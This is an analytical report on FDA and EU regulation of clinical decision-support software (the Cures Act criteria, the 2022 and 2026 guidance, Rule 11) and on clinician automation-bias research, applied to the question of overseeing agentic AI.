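# What the regulation of clinical decision-support software teaches about overseeing agentic AI

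## How medical software came to be regulated, and why agents raise the same questions

Clinical decision-support software gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations for decisions about care. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. It has therefore had to work out which programs need its permission, how far they may act alone, how they may change after release and how people will find out when they fail. Regulators of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, now face much the same questions, both in and outside medicine.

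A sepsis alert is an ordinary piece of decision support. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can kill quickly, and its early signs (a fast pulse, a fever, an abnormal white-cell count) look like those of many lesser problems. The software reads these values from the patient's electronic record, combines them into a score, and displays a warning when the score passes a threshold. It takes no further action. A nurse or doctor looks at the patient, decides whether the warning makes sense, and chooses whether to order antibiotics. Software of this kind is advisory, meaning that a person considers its output before it affects the patient's care.

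### Intended use and the legal meaning of "device"

US law defines a medical device as a product that its maker intends to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body without working chemically as a drug does. Software can be a device on its own. FDA has authority only over software functions that meet this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress. So one hospital program can contain a function that is a device and several that are not.

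A product's legal treatment depends on its intended use, which is the purpose, users and conditions that the maker states for it. This test is the same whether or not the product contains AI. FDA wrote in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted by the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The maker's wording may not be decisive, though. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises developers to look beyond their own claims to what the tool will realistically output and whether it directs or takes action.

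Two diabetes products show how the purpose of software can affect whether its maker seeks FDA clearance. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024. The feature analyzes users' data and gives them wellness recommendations, and Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it needed no submission to FDA before release. UpDoc, a small digital health company, built an app that also takes in glucose readings but tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. That is treatment, and UpDoc sought FDA clearance, which it received in December 2025.

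FDA cleared something narrower than the company's publicity might suggest. The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the glucose targets. The patient reports readings by voice or text to a component called the UpDoc Agent. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm computes the dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app compares it with an older insulin calculator, the d-Nav System, and lists the same intended use for both. Both fall under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", even though they calculate insulin doses. The summary marks clinical studies "Not applicable"; FDA relied on software documentation and on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

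UpDoc bills its app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Yet in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorized any device enabled by generative AI. They are most likely describing different things. On paper, FDA cleared a dose calculator that people can talk to. Its decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

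### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of devices in every class have basic duties such as registering, reporting adverse events and maintaining a quality system. What they must show before selling a device depends mostly on its class and on whether something similar is already on the market.

The most common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective, despite any differences in technology. Makers usually don't need to run a new clinical trial. The chain of comparisons can go back decades. FDA's (2025) clearance letter to UpDoc still refers to devices on the market before May 28, 1976,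 when the Medical Device Amendments were enacted.

De Novo authorization is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. FDA judges the device on its own evidence and creates a classification for it. Later makers can use that device as the predicate for their own 510(k) submissions.

Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for Class III devices. The maker has to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often requires trials and a good deal of money.

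Almost all medical AI has come through the first of these routes, 510(k) clearance. FDA's public list held 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) had 510(k) clearance, 40 had De Novo authorization and 21 had premarket approval. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found the same 510(k) share among the 1,430 authorizations on the list up to the end of 2025. FDA authorized about two AI-enabled devices a year between 1995 and 2015, and 331 in 2025.

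These figures are a little imprecise. An updated version of an old product counts again if it had its own submission. FDA also finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it could miss a device whose summary doesn't include them.

More importantly, a clearance establishes that a device is as safe and effective as a predicate, which does not show that patients do better with it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A search like this will miss unpublished work inside companies and hospitals, but only a large amount of such work would change the finding that few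 devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

### From a score to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually by using other software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) emphasize action in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They describe an agent as a system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment through software that developers call tools. When FDA gave its staff agentic AI in December 2025, it similarly described systems that work by "planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions" (quoted in BioSpace, *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*).

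An agent could replace the sepsis alert and be given the goal of catching sepsis on a ward and starting treatment. It might read a patient's record and find no recent test for lactate, a blood test that helps to show how serious an infection is. It would then order the test. If the result came back high, it would check the pharmacy system for allergies, pick an antibiotic, enter the order and page the nurse. Nobody would have written that sequence of steps in advance, and the agent might follow a different one for the next patient.

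A wrong score wastes some of a doctor's attention or, if the doctor trusts it too much, leads to a bad decision that the doctor still had a chance to stop. A wrong step by the agent can reach the patient directly, and no one can cancel an order for penicillin once the patient has received the dose. Errors can also build on each other, because the agent chose the antibiotic based on a test that it had itself decided to order. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), draws the same contrast from FDA's discussion paper, with a health risk score at one end and software that prescribes medication or starts a set of clinical orders at the other.

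Researchers have so far tested medical agents mostly outside patient care. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical systems that plan, call tools or revise their own work. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, past patient data and small panels of experts. Researchers checked less consistently whether the systems carried out their steps reliably or whether anyone could trace the evidence behind them.

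Autonomy and the power to act are separate properties, though "autonomous" and "agentic" are often used as synonyms. Software is autonomous when its output takes effect without a person deciding on it first. Medicine has had some autonomous software for a while. FDA has cleared SmartAdjust, which doses insulin automatically for people with type 2 diabetes, through the ordinary 510(k) route. But SmartAdjust has one job and can change only one thing. Feng and colleagues describe a program that runs all day unsupervised but can call only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and very little power to act. An agent that asks its user before every step has little autonomy, even if it has dozens of tools. UpDoc's "Agent", despite the name, can do little on its own, because the clinician's plan and the fixed algorithm determine the dose. Device regulators have seen much less software that combines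 autonomy with a lot of power to act.

### From the first software rules to the 2026 discussion paper

Device law is older than nearly all of this software. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, FDA authorized the first device on its AI list in 1995, and by 2005 the agency had guidance on the software documents that makers should submit, with more expected where a fault could do more harm. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 then narrowed the field. It removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, among them administrative programs, electronic patient records and, under four criteria, some decision support for professionals; FDA's current reading of those criteria is in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The next problem was AI that changes after release. In 2019 FDA proposed the change-control plan, a list of future modifications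 that it approves in advance, and it accepted the first such plans as early as 2020. Congress wrote them into law only in 2022, and FDA's final guidance on them for AI devices came in August 2025. Generative AI took up advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025, and then the non-binding discussion paper of August 18, 2026, which also asks about agents. Many in the industry had expected draft guidance by then, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and formal policy may be months or years away. FDA had received hundreds of comments on the paper by early November, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

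FDA approved individual products with change-control plans before the statute and guidance covered such plans. If agents follow the same path, the first few clearances will in effect set much of the policy, whatever the eventual guidance contains.

### Four decisions

Regulators of AI agents in hospitals or banks have to make four decisions that the FDA has already had to make for medical software.

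1. What does the regulator's permission cover? Hall Render notes that agents for care coordination, clinical documentation or patient outreach may fall outside device law altogether, while an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action may fall inside it. A single hospital agent could easily do some of each in one afternoon.
2. How much may the software do alone? Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, by making even a very capable agent consult its user before it acts. If they are right, a regulator can limit the autonomy without having to limit the ability.
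3. Which changes may the maker introduce without coming back? FDA's system judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely as it was. An agent may rest on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which many products depend, and the company behind that model can update it on its own schedule.
4. How will anyone find the failures? FDA is now asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That bargain is only as good as the monitoring.

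The medical precedent will be more useful for some of the four than for others. In some cases it may provide a rule that another regulator could adopt with modest changes, with the change-control plan an obvious candidate. In others it is a warning, since Lunde could connect only three of 1,357 devices to an evaluation of patient outcomes. Sometimes it may provide only terms. Any regulator can borrow the phrase "intended use", but a general-purpose agent whose owner gives it a new goal every day may not have one.

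## Deciding which software needs a regulator's permission

The Cures Act's exclusion, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the device statute, removes decision-support software from the definition of a device only if it meets all four of the section's criteria. If the software fails any of them, its maker usually needs FDA's permission to sell it, though FDA exempts some low-risk products and has chosen not to enforce the rules against others.

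### The four criteria

The criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. As FDA sets them out in its guidance, the software must:

1. not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines;
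3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The image-and-signal criterion leaves FDA in charge of software that interprets raw measurements of the body, which it has regulated for many years. A program that measures a suspected nodule on a CT scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every measurement. Repeated readings are harder to classify because FDA doesn't say how many it takes to turn medical information into a pattern. One glucose result from a laboratory counts as information, while the stream from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. FDA also treats hourly oxygen readings and even five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor as patterns, but it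 lets software interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry.

Under the medical-information criterion, software may use information such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and textbooks, as long as "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to the patient's care. This excludes newer kinds of evidence. FDA gives the example of a program that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not oversee this program, but will oversee it as a device if the maker adds gene variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

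The recommendation criterion has two parts. First, the user must be a health professional, which FDA takes to mean someone with a license, registration or certificate to provide care. Software that gives the same advice to a patient or a relative is a device, so an app like UpDoc's, which tells patients how much insulin to take, could not have used the exclusion. Second, the software must recommend rather than direct. FDA accepts ranked lists of treatments, standard sets of orders for a doctor to choose from, and warnings about drug interactions. It does not accept "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and much of the argument since 2022 has been about what that phrase covers.

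For the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians who the software is for, what information it uses, how it was developed and tested, and what is missing from the patient's data. This can be hard to do well enough. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. FDA still calls it a device, because the doctor can't tell which items in the record it used, whether the results would hold for the doctor's own patients, or which variables mattered most. Many products built on language models would probably have the same problem. The guidance barely mentions AI, and the phrase "AI/ML techniques" appears only once, in a list of methods that a maker might describe.

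FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as failing the independent-review criterion, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review its reasoning. It therefore lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, even though a nurse or doctor looks at the patient before anyone acts on the warning. So a human in the loop doesn't satisfy the criterion if that person lacks the time or information to check the reasoning. Researchers have also run experiments on whether clinicians do check when they can.

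### FDA's 2022 reading and the objections to it

FDA issued drafts in 2017 and 2019 and its first final guidance in September 2022. FDA (2022) read the recommendation criterion strictly. Software failed it if it gave a single answer instead of a list, calculated a patient's risk of a disease, produced a treatment plan for a particular patient, or supported any urgent decision. FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It argued that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it than a doctor who has several to weigh.

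The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked FDA to withdraw the guidance within months. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports the coalition's argument that FDA had exceeded its statutory authority and would discourage companies from developing useful software. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted FDA to accept software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, and to stop treating urgency as an automatic reason for regulation. Part of the legal dispute was about Congress's use of the plural "recommendations", which the law firm Covington thinks FDA relied on heavily.

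In a second petition, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. The reasoning is that software that only gives a professional information resembles speech. An earlier law article, *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), had suggested that the First Amendment might put some of the software in the Cures Act beyond FDA's reach regardless of the Act.

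In an April 2024 letter, Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate HELP Committee, which covers health, asked what evidence FDA had reviewed on automation bias, whether it had any reports of harm to patients, and how many decision-support tools it had classed as devices before the guidance. He also complained that FDA had made a major change through guidance, without the formal rulemaking that would have let people comment. FDA cites little evidence of automation bias, which makes his question about it fair but doesn't show that the bias is absent. Its only citation is a 2004 conference paper from an aeronautics institute, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the 2026 guidance still relies on it.

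Seven members of the House raised a more practical objection in a letter to the new head of FDA's device center. Clinical guidelines sometimes leave only one right answer, they wrote, and software that follows the guidelines will give only one. The objection is hard to answer, because if a program has to show three options when two of them are wrong, the doctor gets a longer list but no better information. Fox, in *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance*, also quotes their warning that many health organizations run hundreds of these tools and need to know which are devices.

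Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, worried about AI in particular. He said device status "could impede or even block" the integration of advanced tools into electronic medical records, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Although some people wanted the guidance withdrawn, MedTech Dive found companies that welcomed its clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software. FDA held its position and restated it in December 2024 in a list of answers to common questions, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*.

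### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA took no public comment before issuing the new version. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
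| Single recommendation | Device | Still a device, but FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score | Device | No general statement; FDA will not enforce the rules against some longer-term scores |
| Time-critical use | Device: fails the recommendation and independent-review criteria | Device: fails mainly the independent-review criterion |
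| Software for patients | Device | Device |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Its logic or methods, data and validation | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs, plus data and validation |

FDA made the main change, on single recommendations, through enforcement discretion, which means it announced that it does not intend to enforce a rule against a class of products. It did not change its reading of the statute. In slides for an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) label these products "Meets all criteria except for Criterion 3", the criterion on recommendations. Even specialists blur this distinction. Cooley tells its clients that software with a single recommendation can now count as "non-device", but FDA still considers it a device and has chosen not to enforce the rule against it.

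For a company planning several years ahead, it matters whether its software falls outside the device definition or is only under enforcement discretion. FDA has no device authority over software outside the definition, but it can start enforcing the rules against software under enforcement discretion by revising a guidance document, and it has just revised one without consulting anyone. Gonzalez and Newberger see no clear reason for using enforcement discretion except that FDA can withdraw it later. Covington notes that FDA also hasn't explained how a developer should determine that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

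FDA deleted the sentence that had made all risk scores devices and added examples of scores it would leave alone. One estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains under oversight. FDA does not say at what point between 24 hours and 90 days oversight ends. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. That worry seems right, because under enforcement discretion no regulator checks the score before a hospital uses it.

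The edits on urgency made less difference than they first appeared to, because FDA moved the subject from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion, and urgent software is still a device. On January 8, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), a law firm's article in National Law Review, noted that at least one passage still listed urgency under the recommendation criterion and suggested that this might be an oversight. FDA reissued the guidance on January 29, and the revision history lists one "minor correction", the deletion of the leftover reference on pages 13 and 14. The correction changed the wording of the January 6 version but not the policy. Several of FDA's examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

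The 2026 guidance gives no new leeway to decision-support software for patients. According to Covington, FDA's drafts before 2022 had proposed enforcement discretion for some of this software, but FDA dropped the idea in 2022 and did not revive it in 2026. The 2026 guidance also leaves open how FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

### One antibiotic program in four versions

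Suppose a company sells a program to doctors who treat adults with mild pneumonia in a clinic. The program reads the patient's symptoms, allergies, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics from the record. None of the treatment decisions are urgent. The company makes four versions, which all use the same algorithm.

The simplest version lists suitable antibiotics in order of preference. Beside each antibiotic, it shows the supporting passage from the clinical guideline, the facts about the patient that matched, and any information it could not find. This version meets all four criteria. FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a list of treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms.

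Another version of the program names one antibiotic. It fails the recommendation criterion, so it is legally a device. FDA will not enforce the device requirements if that drug is the only clinically appropriate choice and the doctor can still see the reasoning. But for many patients, two or three drugs would be appropriate. If the program picks one of them, FDA's enforcement discretion, as worded, does not cover it. The sensible design is to show one drug when the patient's record rules out the others and a list otherwise. FDA accepts much the same design for software that suggests diagnoses.

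The next version drafts the order, with the drug, dose and duration filled in, and waits for the doctor to sign. FDA's closest example is a program that drafts a treatment plan, including medication, for a clinician to review, revise and finalize. FDA puts that program under enforcement discretion, and the draft order probably belongs there too. But an order involves more choices than naming a drug, so it is harder to claim that only one order is appropriate. FDA also considers how automated the software is when it judges whether the doctor can review the recommendation independently. A draft shown beside the guideline and the patient's details has a decent case for passing that test, but one with only a "sign" button probably fails it and so loses the enforcement discretion.

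The last version itself sends the order to the pharmacy. Its output is an action, not a recommendation, and no doctor can review the basis before it takes effect, so it fails both the recommendation and independent-review criteria. Under its discretion for single recommendations, FDA is willing to overlook a failure of the recommendation criterion alone. That discretion can't apply here, even if only one drug would be right, because the software also fails the independent-review criterion. The company therefore needs FDA's permission.

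The algorithm may have chosen the same drug in every version. The company could also turn the plain list into a device, without adding any power to act, by showing the list to patients, selling it for emergencies, or having the program analyze the chest X-ray instead of the radiologist's report.

### The European rule

The European Union has no equivalent of the independent-review exclusion. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers can certify most class I products themselves, but from class IIa upwards they need a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has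 designated to check devices.

All four versions of the antibiotic program, including the list with its sources, would almost certainly need that outside check. A doctor's ability to review the reasoning might affect how likely an error is, but it would not exempt the software from the rule. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, concluded that Rule 11 would generally put software in higher classes than the older directive had.

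In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations, including Rule 11. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the broader aim is to reduce uncertainty for companies and delays for patients while keeping devices safe. A Commission official told RAPS that the new software rule should avoid high classes where the effect on patients is limited, and should follow a risk grid that international device regulators had already agreed on. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from a medical technology trade association, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" in the proposed wording are too open to interpretation. If the antibiotic program gives a list of drugs, it presumably informs a decision, but it is less clear whether naming one drug informs the decision or drives it.

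The revision is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026). The Council, where the member states negotiate, has its own position, and the two will have to agree on a final text. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members sell such checks, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its warning deserves attention because the Commission's proposal came without an impact assessment. The present Rule 11 applies until the new text takes effect.

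### Drawing the line for agents

The American criteria have a large advantage for regulating agents because a regulator can apply them to a product description, which says what the software does and who uses it, before anyone is harmed. The four versions of the antibiotic program have counterparts in a bank, where an agent might list ways to pay a supplier, name one, prepare the transfer or send the money. A financial regulator could require permission for the agent that sends the money without waiting for a customer to lose money.

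Congress also allowed for having drawn the line in the wrong place. The health secretary can bring an excluded function back under device law, after notice and comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Cures Act also requires FDA to report on the excluded software, as FDA did in its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). Senator Cassidy relied on the same standard of serious harm when he accused FDA of regulating without evidence. Device makers must report adverse events to FDA, but makers of excluded software have no such duty under device law, so FDA has the least information about the products it might need to bring back. A regulator of agents could avoid this problem by requiring incident reports for products that do not need permission.

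A line based on intended use is weak because companies can get around it by changing how they describe their products. FDA's policy on wellness products, which it revised on the same day as the decision-support guidance, is an example. In an earlier warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, FDA had said that estimating blood pressure was inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Under the new policy, a wearable may estimate blood pressure without FDA's permission if the maker presents it only as a wellness feature and meets some safety conditions. The wearable may suggest that the user see a professional, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and it surely will, because a product with the same sensor and the same number can be a device or not depending on how it is described.

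Companies can also design their products to avoid regulation. National Law Review describes a concern, which Gottlieb shared, that developers would limit what their products can do to avoid device regulation. Some of these limits are welcome, since a company that shows its sources and leaves the choice to the doctor has made a safer product, even if it did so only to stay unregulated. Developers of agents can avoid regulation with less effort by adding an "approve" button to every step and saying that a person makes all the decisions, even if the agent asks for forty approvals an hour and gives no reasons. A regulator who copies only the distinction between recommending and acting will exempt that product. The independent-review criterion is more useful because it requires the developer to show that the user has the time and information to judge each step.

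Conversational assistants are harder to classify. A doctor might ask one what the guidelines recommend for pneumonia, which is a request for reference material. The doctor then asks which drug this patient should have and gets a single recommendation. Next the doctor uploads the chest X-ray, and the assistant analyzes a medical image. The patient's blood pressure starts to fall, making the decision urgent. Finally the doctor types "order it". Within a few minutes, the assistant has met several different criteria for needing a regulator's permission, although its maker has not released a new product or changed its stated purpose.

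FDA sorts a product into functions and examines the ones that are devices. That works when the X-ray reader is separate software, but a general-purpose model may use the same machinery for both the guideline and the X-ray, leaving no separate function to examine. The regulator could classify the assistant by the most consequential thing it can do, but then nearly every general assistant would need permission. It could instead require the developer to block the uses that need permission. Blocking is fairly dependable for inputs and actions. An assistant that cannot open image files will not read an X-ray, and one with no access to the ordering system cannot place an order, whatever the doctor types. Blocking is much less dependable for advice, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never name just one drug or will always detect that a patient is getting worse.

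For agents, the tools and data that the developer has connected are a better basis for deciding which ones need permission than the developer's stated purpose, because an inspector can check whether an agent has the password to a pharmacy system or a payment account. This check is least useful for agents that control a web browser, since a browser can reach almost anything with a login page.

The limit to health professionals also fits agents badly. Congress could exclude some software partly because its users are trained and can lose their licenses. Most people who give a task to an agent have no such training in the subject, which is often why they use one. If a regulator outside medicine copied the American rule on users, it would have to approve almost every consumer agent, including those that book restaurants. To make the rule usable, the regulator would first need some measure of how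 much harm an error could do.

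## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

The independent-review criterion assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating for each, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

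Intensive-care doctors did much better in an experiment reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed what the doctor believed was an AI's recommendation, and the doctor could revise the doses. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. Someone supervising an agent is in a position close to this.

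The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse followed a script to persuade them to change their minds, they did so only 5% of the time.

Errors would be harder to catch on a real ward, because these doctors had no time pressure and had settled on their own doses before they saw the AI's. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. Their eye-tracking data, from 19 of the doctors, also cast doubt on the independent-review criterion. Doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no extra attention to the AI's explanations and did not go back to the chart or the monitor. They seem to have caught most of the errors by comparing the AI's dose with their own, without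 examining the basis for the AI's recommendation.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong software suggestion may be showing automation bias, or may have made the same mistake alone because the case was hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors in Spain and simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time when they saw its suggestions, and 62% of the time when they didn't. When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched its error in 56% of consultations. The assistant also ran unseen in the other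 consultations, and when it was wrong there, doctors still made the same mistake 39% of the time. The 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and the study is too small to establish whether seeing the suggestions caused it. The study also comes partly from the company that makes the assistant.

Training doesn't reliably help reviewers catch errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT answers available to one group, and that group did significantly worse. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the average effect.

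### Doctors who ignore the software

Hospital prescribing software has the opposite problem, because doctors dismiss most of its warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Phansalkar and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts in different health systems, with a median of 87%. The same review describes an academic medical center whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. The hospital later found that 92% were clinically insignificant, so doctors had to find about four useful alerts among 44 useless ones. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

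Overriding an alert can be good judgment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Of the 882 they overrode, 845 were for patients with a record of taking this kind of painkiller before, and many clinicians may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated it. For patients without such a record, clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts. This suggests that clinicians read alerts that are rare and specific. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the danger that frequent false alarms make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

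A hospital can get clinicians to act on more alerts by making them harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one specialty hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. But hospitals can only use mandatory alerts where the software is nearly always right, because otherwise the alerts block treatment that patients need.

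### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task that the software has taken over. This is convenient to study in colonoscopy because doctors count how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

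Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out weaknesses in the study. It was observational, the earlier and later patients differed, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. However, the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have gone up, which makes the result more worrying.

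Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate without it was then 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was no better than their starting rate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study of 4,712 matched patients at a single center, also found that detection without AI did not decline.

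So the Polish result is a reason to measure reviewers' skills, but it is too early to assume that those skills fade. None of these studies lasted long enough to cover doctors who have never worked without AI. A doctor who has only approved an agent's prescriptions may never develop the judgment that let the intensive-care doctors notice a bad dose.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that supervised AI can work comes from a randomized trial of 105,934 Swedish women. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compared the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with a method in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram.

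With AI, screening detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they did, since the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

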